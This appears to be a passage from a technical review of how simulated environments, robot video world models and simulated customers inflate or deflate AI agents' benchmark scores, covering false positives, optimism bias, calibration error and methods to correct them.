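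An experiment with training data shows why it is risky to judge a simulator by its consistency ratio alone. Li and colleagues trained one SciWorld simulator on 4,000 runs by GPT-4o and another on 1,000 runs from each of four agents, then tested both with four other agents. The mixed data raised GPT-4o-mini's consistency ratio from 0.49 to 0.81 and the average for the four test agents from 0.83 to 0.91. Their average simulated score rose from 25.9% to 43.5%, against a real average of 37.2%, so it went from 11 points too low to 6 points too high. The error was smaller overall but larger for GPT-4-turbo, whose score went from 4 points too low to 14 points too high as its ratio rose from 1.06 to 1.16.

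During replay, the agent can't read a real error message and change its plan, so one bad command early in a run can make the rest of the run fail. This is why so many of Qwen3-32B's TextWorld runs failed on replay. In WebShop, a replayed click may also fail because the simulator invented a product that the real store doesn't sell. Li and colleagues found that invented search results were a large part of the problem there. When they started GPT-4o's simulated runs from real search results, its consistency ratio rose from 56% to nearly 100%.

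Huang and colleagues recommend replay as the definitive check before anyone draws conclusions about deployment from simulated scores. That seems right for someone who wants to reuse the runs, for example to execute a plan made in simulation. Replay is less suitable for checking a score, because a score is meant to estimate how often the agent succeeds when it can react, and checking that requires paired trials. Replay is more useful for finding the fault afterwards, because the first step where the real reply differs from the simulated one shows the simulator's error.

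### Giving the simulator rules and a memory

Trace2Env, the system in *From Traces to Agentic Worlds*, tries to supply the missing rules and state without training a model. A language model turns recordings of the environment into a document called a worldbook, which lists the available commands and the things that can change, such as where an object is. The worldbook also keeps the original replies and adds general rules drawn from them. If a command worked in one recording and failed in another, comparing the two may reveal a condition that the second didn't meet. Each rule stays linked to the recorded steps that support it, and the system applies a rule automatically only if it has enough support.

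The ALFWorld worldbook came from recordings of 40 successful runs, which included mistakes such as invalid commands and attempts to pick something up with full hands. During a test, a language model uses the worldbook, along with a record of the current state and a log of earlier steps, to propose a reply.

In the tissue-box task, Trace2Env correctly returned "Nothing happens" for the "put" command. The agent checked what it was carrying, found it still had the box, and tried another wording, which also failed. At step 23 it asked for help and got a list of commands that included "move". It finished the task at step 29, and the same commands worked on replay.

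With Trace2Env, simulated success across the 100 ALFWorld tasks was 88% and replayed success was 85%, against a real rate of 93%. The consistency ratio rose from 0.03 to 0.91, and most runs now work in the real game. The score alone doesn't show this improvement, because it went from 4 points too high to 5 points too low.

The SciWorld results are weaker. The agent actually succeeded on 34 of 40 tasks (85%). The prompted simulator recorded 37 successes (92.5%), but only 18 tasks (45%) succeeded on replay. Trace2Env recorded 35 successes (87.5%), and 24 tasks (60%) succeeded on replay. Inflation was therefore one task with Trace2Env and three with the prompted simulator, but differences this small, including the six extra replayed successes, could well be chance. Even with Trace2Env, at least 11 of the 35 simulated successes failed on replay.

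It is also hard to tell which part of Trace2Env helps. The full-run tests compare only the complete system with a bare prompt, so in ALFWorld a plain list of valid commands might have achieved much of the same gain. The researchers removed parts of the system one at a time when predicting single replies in a computer terminal, and removing the state record lowered a 100-point quality score by 1.0 point, with a standard error of 0.8. But those tests supply the true history before every prediction, so they can't measure how much a state record helps once the simulator's own mistakes accumulate, which is when it should matter most.

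When Trace2Env discards a change that failed validation, its default settings still send the agent the proposed reply. The agent could then read that a box is on the table while the system's record has it in the agent's hands. The worldbook also can't contain rules that never came up in a recorded run, and weak agents are the most likely to run into those rules. The full-run results come from an agent that completes 85% to 93% of real tasks, so they don't show whether Trace2Env would stop a weak agent's false positives. In the terminal tests, each Trace2Env reply took an average of five model calls instead of one and cost about 19 cents instead of 4.

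### Training a simulator to preserve the agent's next action

Huang and colleagues trained the Word2World simulators further, on the premise that a simulated reply is good enough if the agent would do the same thing after reading it as after reading the real reply. Similar wording doesn't guarantee this. When they removed the product the agent was about to click from WebShop pages, the altered pages still scored 0.96 out of 1 for word overlap. When they removed irrelevant products instead, the pages scored only 0.80, although the agent could continue as before.

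Their alternative is the behaviour-consistency reward. It uses recorded steps from GPT-4o's runs, each with the history so far, the real reply and the action that GPT-4o took next. The simulator writes its own version of the reply. A separate language model, the reference agent, then estimates how likely the recorded action is after each version. The reference agent is Qwen3-8B, and it doesn't change during training. Its estimate is an average log-probability per token (a word or piece of a word):

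ℓ(reply) = (1 / number of tokens in the action) × log P(action | history, reply)

The reward is the negative of the gap between the two estimates:

R = −|ℓ(simulated reply) − ℓ(real reply)|

The best possible reward is 0, when the real and simulated replies make the recorded action equally likely. If ℓ is −0.2 after the real reply and −1.2 after a simulated page without the target product, then R = −1. The reward is also −1 if ℓ is −1.5 after the real reply and −0.5 after the simulated one. This symmetry matters for false positives because it penalises a simulator for making the right action more obvious than it really is. In training, the researchers convert R to e^R, which lies between 0 and 1 (here about 0.37). The simulator writes five candidate replies for each step, and reinforcement learning makes the better ones in each group more likely. On a similar scale, WebShop pages scored 0.10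 when the target product was removed and 0.76 when the irrelevant products were removed.

In TextWorld, this training reduced false positives from 42.5% to 9.5% of tasks for Qwen3-0.6B, and from 34.5% to 17% for Qwen3-1.7B. The new simulator also ranked the two agents correctly, with simulated scores of 9.5% and 19.5%. However, most of the recorded successes of weak agents were still false. For Qwen3-1.7B, 34 of the 39 successes in the new simulator were false positives, a share of 87%, down from 92%.

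The correction was much smaller for stronger agents. Qwen3-8B now scored 97% instead of 100%, but its real success rate was 87%, so the new simulator still passed at least 20 of the agent's 26 real failures. The training cut the false positive rate f to under 10% for the weakest agent, whose score had been the most inflated, but left it above 75% for Qwen3-8B.

It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the reward. Huang and colleagues trained comparison simulators on the same data with ordinary text-matching rewards, but they give false positive counts only for the original simulator and the one with the new reward. With a word-overlap reward, Qwen3-8B's simulated score fell to 97.5%, practically the same as 97%. Some of the reduction in false positives may come from extra training on difficult steps. The weak agents' results are also puzzling because every recorded action came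 from GPT-4o, so the reward doesn't directly measure how a weak agent would react.

The researchers' main evidence for the reward is the pairwise ratio, which they compared across 16 combinations of environment, base model and agent. The new simulators beat the originals in 13 and tied in 3, with an average gain of 0.05. In WebShop, Qwen3-8B's ratio rose from 0.345 to 0.483, which means 14 of its 29 real successes survived replay instead of 10. However, the 16 combinations involve only four newly trained simulators, each trained once. The results therefore don't show how much the gains would vary with repeated training, and the statistical test overstates the strength of the evidence by treating the 16 comparisons as independent. The gains also depend on the reference agent. With Ministral-3-8B as the reference, Qwen3-8B's ratio stayed at 0.345, although Qwen3-32B's rose more than it had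 with the original reference agent.

### Simulators that make tasks harder

Errors in language-model simulators don't always favor the agent. In the real WebShop, four Qwen3 agents averaged between 8 and 17 steps per task and never ran out of steps. In the simulated store, between 82% and 97% of their runs reached the 50-step limit. The further training barely changed this.

Huang and colleagues give two explanations. One is that the simulator doesn't reproduce the signal that a purchase is complete, so the agent keeps browsing. The other is that agents get stuck in loops when the pages are long. The first seems more likely to be the main cause, since the same agents never ran out of steps in the real store, but the study doesn't separate their effects.

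The agents failed differently in the simulated store than in the real one. In the real store, Qwen3-0.6B's most common failure was buying the wrong item (72%), while about three quarters of the failures of two larger agents, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B, came from stopping before they bought anything. In the simulated store, at least 98.9% of failures were timeouts. Even GPT-5, whose simulated score matched its real score, timed out in 62% of its simulated runs. A developer who trusted that score and then read the failed runs would try to fix endless browsing, a problem these agents don't have in the real store.

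In Li and colleagues' experiments, the simulated WebShop was also too hard on average. Seven agents averaged a 30.2% success rate in the real WebShop, compared with 21.8% in the Word2World simulator built on Qwen2.5-7B and 26.4% in the one built on Llama-3.1-8B.

Simulated online services can lower scores too. In *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI*, Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2025) gave agents 158 requests that required calls to web services. The agents handled the requests with the real services, with GPT-4o imitating the services, and with MirrorAPI, a smaller model they had trained to imitate them using about 95,000 requests and replies from more than 7,000 services. Agents scored significantly lower with GPT-4o than with the real services, but their scores with MirrorAPI were close to those with the real services.

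This is surprising, because GPT-4o was particularly bad at imitating rejected calls. An AI judge rated its replies to them at 2.1 out of 10, compared with 5.9 for successful calls to services of the same kind. If GPT-4o was inventing results where the real service would return an error, one might expect scores to rise. The way this benchmark decides success may explain why they didn't. In the text games, the simulator's own output marks the task as complete, so a lenient simulator produces successes directly. Here a separate model judges the agent's work, and an agent that receives useless data will struggle to give a useful answer. Guo and colleagues did not test this explanation. They also kept only requests for which all the real services were working, so their real scores don't reflect the outages agents would meet in ordinary use.

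Simulators sometimes reject valid actions for spurious reasons, which produces false negatives instead of false positives. In one *EnvSimBench* test, a model simulates a tool that stores wildlife sightings. The call adds three valid records, which the real tool accepts, but four of the language models rejected all three. DeepSeek-V3.2 rejected them as duplicates made within a minute of each other, although they were more than eleven days apart. The other three models rejected valid latitudes such as 38.75. The tool's code, which was in the prompt, contained neither rule. In another test, DeepSeek-V3.2 refused to complete a task because it was "already completed", although the state in the prompt listed it as in progress.

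### Checking one reply at a time

*EnvSimBench* helps separate mistakes about rules from mistakes of memory, because the model doesn't have to remember anything. For each of 400 tool calls, the model receives the complete current state and the tool's code, and has to predict the reply and every change to the state. Liu and colleagues obtained the correct answers by running the code.

All seven language models correctly left the state unchanged on all 20 calls that the tool rejected. They were also right on almost all of the 80 successful calls that change nothing. On the 300 calls that change something, they got the whole new state right only 10% to 23% of the time. Their success rate was 36% to 72% on calls that required one change and at most 4% on calls that required five.

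The first result suggests that models rarely let a forbidden action change the state when they are given the rule. If so, the tissue-box error came mainly from not knowing the rule, and giving a simulator the environment's code or documentation should prevent many similar errors. However, the test included only twenty rejected calls. A general tendency to predict "no change" would also produce a perfect score on those calls, and many models wrongly predicted no change on the harder ones.

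Wrong states often come with correct replies. For four of the seven models, when a call made three or more changes and the model got the state wrong, its reply was still exactly right at least half the time. In one example, a tool that verifies a one-time password has to update five fields. Six models wrote the correct reply, but none produced the correct state. Some of these mistakes are harmless. One of the five fields is the time of the call, which no model could know without running the code, and fields of this kind appear in about a quarter of such failures. Other mistakes, such as leaving out a record that a later step needs, would matter later in a run, and the agent would get no warning until then. *EnvSimBench* tests only single steps, without agents, so it doesn't measure how much these mistakes would change a benchmark score.

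When developers can't run the real code, they can compare the simulator's replies with recordings of real ones. Guo and colleagues did this with the simulator MirrorAPI for StableToolBench, a benchmark of agents that use web services. MirrorAPI's replies earned average ratings between 6.9 and 8.8 out of 10 on its general tests, but only 4.8 on 200 recorded calls from StableToolBench. After the researchers trained MirrorAPI on about 110,000 other calls from the same records, its average rose to 8.8. A simulator's ratings on general tests are therefore a poor guide to its performance on a particular benchmark, and the recordings used to check it should come from that benchmark.

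The recordings also need to include rejected calls. Many datasets leave these out because people usually collect examples of calls that work. Guo and colleagues kept about 10,000 calls with missing or incorrect parameters in MirrorAPI's training data. On rejected calls to services outside that data, MirrorAPI's average rating was 8.3, compared with 2.1 for GPT-4o.

Even a good set of recordings tests a simulated environment only one step at a time, after a correct history. Word2World predicted 79% of WebShop replies exactly and 71% of TextWorld replies, partly because TextWorld can describe the same state in several ways. On full runs it did better in TextWorld, where its average consistency ratio was 0.92, compared with 0.67 in WebShop.

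## Robot simulators that turn failures into successes

In a text game, an action fails when it breaks a rule, but a robot's action more often fails because the gripper closes just beside a cup or holds it too loosely. A video world model has to predict such failures from images and a list of movements, without any record of where the cup is or how slippery it is. When it gets the outcome wrong, it often shows the robot completing a task that the real robot would have failed.

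### From the first image to the score

In *GroundedDream*, Liu and colleagues test robot agents on LIBERO, a physics-engine benchmark with tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate. Each run starts with one true image from each of two cameras. The agent reads the instruction, looks at the images and proposes 16 small movements, which cover 0.8 seconds. A video model then generates the next 16 frames from the same images, the instruction and the movements. The agent sees the last of those frames and proposes 16 more movements. After 15 rounds the video is 12 seconds long, and only its first frame is true.

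A separate classifier then estimates, for each eight-frame stretch of the video, how likely it is that the robot has completed the task. The run counts as a success if the average of the two highest estimates passes a fixed threshold.

A wrong frame also changes what the agent does next. If the video shows the bowl rising after a missed grasp, the agent sees a bowl in its gripper and carries it to the plate. The rest of the run is then consistent with the mistake, as it was with the tissue boxes in ALFWorld.

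*DreamTrue* removes the feedback between the agents and the video model. Four agents act in the physics engine RoboTwin, for 240 runs in total. The video model then receives the complete list of movements from each run and generates a video of the result, and people who don't know which model made the video judge whether the task succeeded. Since the movements are identical, each pair of outcomes shows whether the generated video reproduced the result in RoboTwin. However, the agents never react to the generated images, so the test misses any errors that build up through their reactions.

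Both studies and *PrimeSim* treat a physics engine as the real environment, so their error figures leave out the further gap between the engine and a physical robot.

### Why a missed grasp looks like a success

People who record robot demonstrations mostly keep the successful ones. In those recordings, a cup nearly always rises after a gripper closes near it. A model can predict most of the training videos well by learning what usually happens in such a scene, while making little use of the exact movements. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *MiraBench*, call the resulting error optimism bias and describe it as a product:

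P(video | scene, actions) ∝ P(video | scene) × (effect of the actions)

Here P(video | scene) is the probability of a video given only the opening scene. Training on successes makes this probability much higher for videos of success than for videos of failure. If the actions have only a weak effect, a movement that misses the cup can't outweigh this bias.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) prove a simple version of this in *World Models Dream of Success*. Suppose each scene x in the training data appears with only one sequence of actions, π(x), and a model g(x, a) predicts success from the scene and the actions. Then the model h(x) = g(x, π(x)) ignores the actions but makes the same predictions on the training data, so the data give no reason to prefer g.

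A model can no longer fit the data by ignoring actions if a scene appears twice, once with actions that succeed and once with actions that fail. A model that ignores actions has to give both cases the same probability of success, q. Its combined error on the pair, −log q − log(1 − q), is then at least 2 log 2, the error from giving each case a probability of one half. The proof shows only that ignoring actions can fit the usual data, so a trained model may still learn something about actions from similar scenes.

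Liu and colleagues also blame the training method. Video models normally learn by reducing errors across the whole picture, but whether a grasp holds can depend on the few pixels where the fingers touch the object. When they simply trained their model for longer, the pixel error kept falling slowly, but the model soon stopped getting better at telling successful actions from failing ones.

Xu and colleagues used only successful demonstrations to adapt an existing video model, Ctrl-World, to a scene where a physical robot arm, a Franka, picks up a cup and moves it. In one failed run, the arm carried out an altered set of commands and let go of the cup. Given the same commands, the video model showed the gripper still holding it.

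In 65 of 71 failed runs, the model's prediction was closer to a recording of success than to the recording of the actual failure. This comparison uses a numerical measure of image similarity, which is harsher on the model than human judgment is. In a later set of 15 failures, the measure classed 13 predictions as successes, while a majority of three human raters saw a success in 8.

### Testing video models with altered actions

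To measure the bias, Yang and colleagues alter successful demonstrations of a task so that they should fail. One alteration halves the hand's grip commands partway through. Others open the hand too early, bend the wrists by 0.8 radians (about 46 degrees) or scale up the arm's approach by 30%. The opening image stays the same. Optimism bias is the share of these failures that the video model shows as successes. It corresponds to the false positive rate f, but is measured on altered demonstrations instead of an agent's own mistakes.

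The benchmark covers twelve model configurations. For the six that take motor commands, the bias ranged from 51% to 87%. For the six that take written instructions, it ranged from 13% to 69%, but their test was easier because the instruction describes the failure, for example by saying that the robot releases the apple too soon. One model, Cosmos-GR1 14B, took both kinds of input and had a bias of 85% with motor commands and 69% with text. The results for motor commands are the relevant ones for testing robot agents, because those agents output movements.

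Further training on mostly successful runs can make the bias worse. After such training, the smaller version of a model called DreamDojo went from completing 14% of ordinary tasks to completing 92%, but its bias rose from 51% to 77%. The larger version improved about as much on ordinary tasks, and its bias stayed at 87%.

The exact percentages are less trustworthy than the pattern. Before the extra training, the larger DreamDojo completed only 18% of ordinary tasks, which is hard to reconcile with showing success on 87% of the altered ones. The bias check seems to depend partly on whether the altered video still resembles the unaltered one, which isn't the same as showing a completed task.

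*MiraBench* also counts every altered sequence as a failure, but nobody ran the sequences to check. When Xu and colleagues ran the same kinds of alteration in LIBERO, 1,196 of 1,680 attempts still succeeded. With the weakened grip, none of 56 attempts failed at a severity of 0.4, and 40 of 56 failed at 0.6. *MiraBench* uses a severity of 0.5. The robots and tasks differ, so these rates don't carry over directly, but some of the sequences that *MiraBench* counts as failures may well succeed. A video model that correctly predicted one of those successes would be marked as biased.

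Another benchmark, WorldSimProbe, avoids this problem by using movements that its makers confirmed never touch the object. *PrimeSim* reports that five existing video models scored between 57.8 and 77.5 for not inventing contact, where higher is better, and that the PrimeSim model scored 85.7. These models therefore do invent contact, although the exact frequency in *MiraBench* is uncertain.

### Weak agents gain, and some strong agents lose

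The 240 runs in *DreamTrue* give both error rates directly. The agents really succeeded in 96 runs and failed in 144.

| Video model | False positives / real failures (f) | Misses / real successes (m) | Simulated success rate (real: 40%) | Mean absolute error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ctrl-World | 26/144 (18%) | 13/96 (14%) | 45.4% | 12.9 |
| DreamTrue | 12/144 (8%) | 11/96 (11%) | 40.4% | 7.1 |

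Ctrl-World's scores were too high mainly where the agents rarely succeeded, because its video often showed failed grasps as successful. About a quarter of the successes it recorded were false (26 of 109), compared with about an eighth for DreamTrue (12 of 97).

These counts also show that error rates estimated from success rates alone can be wrong. The line fitted to Ctrl-World's scores implied an f of about 9% and almost no misses, but the true figures are about 18% and 14%. If those rates were the same for every combination of agent, task and difficulty, the line's slope would be 0.68 instead of 0.919. The fitted line is steeper, probably because f was higher, or m lower, in the combinations where agents did well. Each combination has only ten runs, so chance may also explain some of the difference.

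Liu and colleagues found the same pattern when agents did react to the generated images, both in Ctrl-World and in their own model before correction. Scores rose most for the weaker versions of an agent, so the differences between versions shrank. One version of an agent called π0 turned on a stove in 42% of real attempts, compared with 54% in Ctrl-World and 58% in the uncorrected model.

Some of this inflation comes from the judge. On true LIBERO videos, the classifier for one group of tasks marked 24 of 224 failures (11%) as successes, so an agent that always failed would score about 11% even if the video model were perfect. The agent that failed from all 25 unfamiliar bowl positions scored 36%, or nine false successes. The judge's usual error rate would account for only about three of them.

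The main evidence that simulators can also underestimate agents comes from the publicly available video model in *PrimeSim*, which made its largest errors on the three strongest of eight agents, scoring them 12 to 18 points too low. Each agent ran from the same 300 starting positions in LIBERO and in the video model. The mean absolute error over all eight was 8.3 points, which leaves an average of about 4.7 for the other five. For a developer deciding whether an agent is good enough to release, scores that are too low are as much of a problem as scores that are too high.

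The uncorrected video model in *GroundedDream* both overstated and understated robots' success on two similar tasks. It therefore isn't safe to assume that a video model always overstates success, or to subtract a standard amount from its scores.

### A correlation near 1 with the wrong scores

The public video model's scores in *PrimeSim* had a Pearson correlation of 0.91 with the physics engine's, but the model underrated the best agent by 18 points. Correlation measures only how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line. Apart from sampling noise, the invented simulator with an f of 30% and an m of 10% would have a correlation of exactly 1, although it more than triples the score of an agent with a real success rate of 10%.

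The correlation also tends to be higher when the agents differ widely in ability. Suppose the simulator's errors have a standard deviation of 6 points and are unrelated to the agents' ability. If the agents' real success rates have a standard deviation of 20 points, the expected correlation is about 20/√(20² + 6²), or 0.96. If that standard deviation is only 5 points, the expected correlation falls to 0.64, although the simulator is just as accurate. Most published correlations come from agents that differ widely, but developers are often choosing between similar versions, where the lower figure is closer to what they should expect.

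The mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) better reflects how serious a ranking error is, because it counts the real gap in success rate between agents that the simulator puts in the wrong order. In the public model's results, the agent with a real success rate of 85% scored 66.7%, below the 79% agent (67.0%) and the 82% agent (69.3%). Each agent's largest real gap from an agent it was misordered with is therefore 6 points for the 85% agent, 3 for the 82% agent and 6 for the 79% agent. Averaged over all eight agents, these gaps give an MMRV of at least 0.019, and any other misplaced agents would add to it.

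A developer who chose the top scorer of these three would lose only 3 points of real success, so the ranking is useful. But they would believe that the chosen agent succeeds 69% of the time, when the true figure is 82%. The PrimeSim model did better, ranking all eight agents correctly with scores that were never more than 7 points off.

### Training video models on failures

Liu and colleagues corrected their video model by training it on the agents' own runs, failures included. The model receives the opening images and the actions of a recorded run and generates 64 frames in four blocks, each starting from the last frame it generated. A second network, called the critic, compares the generated video with the recording. It works on the output of V-JEPA 2, a video model whose internal features reflect how a scene changes more than how it looks. The critic learns to give recorded videos higher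 scores than generated ones, and the difference estimates how far apart they are:

distance ≈ average score of recorded videos − average score of generated videos

The video model then learns to reduce this distance. Because both videos follow the same actions, the critic can penalise a video in which the bowl rises after a missed grasp, even if it looks realistic.

The researchers measured the improvement by how often the judge scored a successful sequence of actions above a failing one, where 50% is chance. The rate was 71% with the original model. Training the model on the agents' runs and its own generated frames accounted for more than half of the gain, raising the rate to 79%, and adding the critic raised it to 85%.

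They also ran the corrected model in the test with the moved bowl, with 25 runs for each row:

| Task and bowl position | Real success rate | Original model | Corrected model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1, usual position | 68% | 60% | 64% |
| Task 1, unfamiliar position | 0% | 36% | 4% |
| Task 2, usual position | 84% | 100% | 92% |
| Task 2, unfamiliar position | 68% | 88% | 76% |

The corrected model was closer in all four rows, and it reproduced the collapse on task 1 that the original model had largely hidden. It was still 8 points too high in both rows of task 2 and for the π0 version on the stove task.

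The researchers also used a physical robot to record training data and to test agents before and after they trained inside the video models. Across four tasks with 50 trials each, agents succeeded 31% of the time before training, 39% after training in the original model and 51% after training in the corrected one. An agent that trains in a lenient simulator gets rewarded for movements that don't work, so the higher success rate with the corrected model is indirect evidence that the correction removed some false successes. It doesn't show how closely either model's scores would match an agent's success rate on a physical robot.

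*DreamTrue* tries to correct the bias without recording new failures. The researchers shift the final position of the robot's hand in a recorded movement, so that the hand may miss the object, and have the video model generate several possible results. Because there is no real video to compare these with, a scoring model trained on human labels checks them for visible faults, such as an object that rises without being held. The video model then learns to avoid these faults. In 160 test cases, this reduced the share of videos with a faulty interaction from 48% to 6%.

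The scoring model receives the video but not the commands, so a realistic video of a successful grasp can score well even if the commanded movement would have missed. Mean error was 12.9 points for Ctrl-World and 7.1 for DreamTrue, but the two models have different architectures and training data. *DreamTrue* doesn't compare success rates before and after the training on altered movements, so it isn't clear how much of the difference that training explains.

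### Why altered actions need to be run

Xu and colleagues' method, CureWM, keeps the opening movements of a successful demonstration and alters the rest at several levels of severity. They run each version in a physics engine or on a physical robot and record whether it actually succeeds. They then add both the failures and the versions that still succeed to the model's original training data, and continue training in the usual way. The added data provides the paired examples needed for their proof, in which similar starting situations lead to different outcomes.

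Their main experiment uses Cosmos Policy, a model that predicts future images and a value that should be high when the actions will succeed. They added 242 failures and 580 successes from LIBERO to the training data, then tested the model on 484 failures and 1,196 successes from altered versions of other demonstrations. With values above 0.5 counted as predicted successes, the false positive rate f fell from 80% to 30%. The miss rate m, which Xu and colleagues call the false positive rate, rose from 31% to 38%.

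The repair lowered the sum of f and m from 1.11 to 0.68. At 1.11, a benchmark that used this value as its success check would give better agents slightly lower scores. At 0.68, better agents would score higher, but the differences between agents would shrink to about a third of their real size.

A low f isn't enough on its own, because a model can get one by predicting failure for everything. On a group of longer LIBERO tasks, Cosmos Policy passed only 2.5% of failures, but it also rejected more than 99% of successes, both before and after the repair. Xu and colleagues therefore also report the value gap, which is the average value for successful actions minus the average for failing ones. They used it to compare several kinds of training data:

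| Altered runs added to the original data | False positive rate (f) | Value gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 0.003 |
| Failures and successes, correctly labelled | 30% | 0.282 |
| Failures only | 49% | 0.152 |
| Failures and successes, all labelled as failures | 58% | 0.103 |

The last row shows the result of assuming, as *MiraBench* does, that every altered action fails. On the failures used in training, this version looked better than the correctly labelled one, with an f of 10% instead of 17%. But it had also learned to give successful actions low values, averaging 0.147. On new cases, its f was almost twice that of the correctly labelled version, and its value gap was about a third as large. It still separated successes from failures better than the original model did, but much of its apparent improvement came from giving lower values to actions in general, including successful ones.

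The benefit of including successes is less certain. Across repeated training runs, f ranged from 30% to 43% for the full method and from 43% to 49% with failures only, so the two ranges almost meet.

Failures from the agent's own runs helped much less than altered demonstrations. In a shorter comparison with 140 failures of each kind, the value gap was 0.014 with the agent's own failures and 0.124 with altered demonstrations. The agent's failures lowered the values of successful and failing actions by similar amounts. However, the test cases were also altered demonstrations, which favours training on the same kind of data. A benchmark has to recognise the failures that agents actually produce, and this comparison doesn't test that.

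On the physical Franka arm, the repair used 90 failed and 24 successful altered runs of the cup task, plus 31 ordinary demonstrations. In two tests with 15 failures each, the image-similarity measure classed 27 of 30 predictions from a model trained only on ordinary demonstrations as successes, compared with 10 of 30 from the repaired model. Human raters saw no successes among the repaired model's predictions in the first test. The samples are small and cover one robot and one task, but they are direct evidence that the method can reduce false successes on hardware.

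The repair works best on kinds of failure included in the training data. Xu and colleagues left out one kind of alteration at a time during training, then tested the model on it. In one set of failures, f for a weakened grip still fell from 60% to between 24% and 40%, so the model had learned something general about grip. For a tilted wrist, however, f rose from 58% to 70%. Weak agents can fail in ways missing from the training data, and a repaired video model may still show those failures as successes.

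## Simulated users who make tasks easier

In τ-bench, ordinary code runs the database and the success check. When the agent cancels an order, the database records the cancellation, and at the end a program compares the database with the expected final state. This check has its own faults, but the score can also be wrong because a language model plays the customer, and what the agent does depends on what the customer tells it.

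Suppose a customer wants to exchange a keyboard for one with clicky switches and a backlight, but would rather keep the old one if the shop has no such model. A real customer might mention the switches first, the backlight when the agent offers a choice, and the fallback only after hearing that nothing matches. The agent has to ask, search, report back and ask again. A simulated customer who says all of this in the opening message removes most of that work, along with the risk that the agent forgets a question. A simulated customer who stays patient after a mistake also gives the agent another try, when a real customer might have left.

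A cooperative simulated customer doesn't always inflate the score, even if it usually makes the conversation easier. If the customer accepts the wrong keyboard as a compromise, the database ends up in the wrong state and an exact check records a failure. The same reply would raise the score in a benchmark that counts a satisfied customer as a success.

### One air purifier, two customers

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced τ-bench's simulated customer with people but kept the agent, database and success check. In one retail task, a customer named Daiki Johnson wants to return an air purifier. The agent asked for the customer's name, ZIP code and, if possible, order number.

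The human participant typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273". The agent failed to verify the customer and asked again, so the participant tried a username with the same ZIP code. When the agent later asked which order included the purifier, the participant wasn't sure. The return took eight turns.

GPT-4o, playing the same customer, gave the name and ZIP code in a full sentence and added that it didn't remember the order number. The agent found the order immediately. The simulated customer then confirmed the item, the order number and a PayPal refund in one message, and the task took three turns.

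Both customers had given the same name and ZIP code, so the simulator had revealed nothing extra by the time the agent found the order. The agent may have misread the participant's unlabelled fragment, or the check may have failed by chance. Either way, the longer conversation gave the agent more opportunities to make a mistake, such as returning an item from another order. If every turn carried a 3% risk of a mistake that made the task fail, an agent would succeed in 91% of three-turn conversations but only 78% of eight-turn ones.

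An airline conversation from the same study shows how an agreeable simulated customer could lower the score. The customer wanted help with a New York to Chicago trip, but the agent had the wrong reservation. The human participant refused the changes and twice said the reservation was wrong. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, apologised and told the agent to add three checked bags to a Seattle to Dallas trip. If the bags belonged on the New York to Chicago trip, that reply would have caused the task to be scored as a failure when the agent could still have corrected its mistake.

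### 451 people and 31 simulators

A total of 451 people played the customer in 165 airline and retail tasks. Each task was run three times, always with GPT-5.2 as the agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time, which is the real success rate θ. Most general-purpose language models gave a higher rate when they played the customer. The highest was 77.8%, an inflation of 14.2 points. Even with no misses, that simulator must have passed at least 39% of the real failures (14.2/36.4). Luck probably raised the 77.8% a little, since it is the highest result from many simulators.

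The behaviour of people and simulators differed in several ways:

| Behaviour | People | Simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Turns of three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Turns with a polite expression | 15.3% | 49.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Turns that express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% (GPT-4o) |
| Turns that propose another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% (GPT-4o) |
| Identifiers per turn, such as order numbers and email addresses | 2.6 | 4.8 (UserLM-8B) |

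Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulators create an "easy mode" for agents. This is plausible, but the study didn't change one behaviour at a time, so the results don't show which behaviours raised the score. UserLM-8B, a model trained to write like a user, gave almost twice as many identifiers per turn as people did, yet the agent succeeded less often with it than with people. The same was true of the other three specialised simulators. The researchers attribute the lower success rates to the simulators' poor instruction-following, and UserLM-8B did sometimes introduce itself as a customer service agent.

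The human results have weaknesses too. Participants acted out a written brief, and a GPT-5 judge removed conversations in which they followed it poorly. When an author labelled 51 conversations by hand, the judge had rejected 6 of the 40 good ones and accepted 2 of the 11 bad ones. People who lose track of a brief are more likely to fail, so this filter probably raised the human success rate and reduced the measured inflation.

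### Calibration error across task difficulty

A simulator can have an accurate overall score because it is too easy on some tasks and too hard on others. To detect this, Zhou and colleagues sorted the tasks into five groups by difficulty, which they defined as the agent's average success rate across all the simulators. They then calculated the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between simulated and human success in each group, weighted by the number of tasks:

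ECE = Σ (tasks in group / all tasks) × |simulated success rate − real success rate|

Here is an invented example with three groups:

| Tasks | Share of all tasks | Simulated success | Real success | Absolute gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 40% | 95% | 85% | 10 |
| Moderate | 40% | 70% | 50% | 20 |
| Hard | 20% | 20% | 30% | 10 |

The ECE is 0.4 × 10 + 0.4 × 20 + 0.2 × 10, or 14 points. The overall success rates are 70% and 60%, so inflation is only 10 points. It is smaller than the ECE because the gap on hard tasks has the opposite sign and partly cancels the other gaps.

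The size of a simulator's overall inflation can't exceed its ECE, because gaps in opposite directions cancel. The ECE was below 14 points for 21 of the 27 general-purpose models, so the 14.2-point inflation is an extreme result. GPT-4o had an ECE of 9.6, so it was off by at most 9.6 points overall.

Even these figures are quite noisy. When the researchers compared groups of human participants with each other, the ECE was 8.1 points. With about 33 tasks in a difficulty group, chance alone can produce gaps of that size. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ECE was also 8.1, so by this measure it predicted the agent's success with people about as well as another group of people did.

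### Sounding human and getting the score right

The User-Sim Index combines this calibration error with five other comparisons between simulators and people:

Index = (D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100 × (1 − ECE) + Eval) / 6

In this formula, ECE is a fraction, so 9.6 points is 0.096. D1 to D4 measure communication style, how the customer gives information, how it handles clarification and how it reacts to errors. Eval measures how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match human ratings.

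Each of the four behaviour scores is the average of several comparisons, each calculated as 100 × 2 × (smaller value) / (sum of both values). GPT-4o gets 100 × 2 × 15.3 / (15.3 + 49.0), or about 48, for polite turns and about 7 for short turns.

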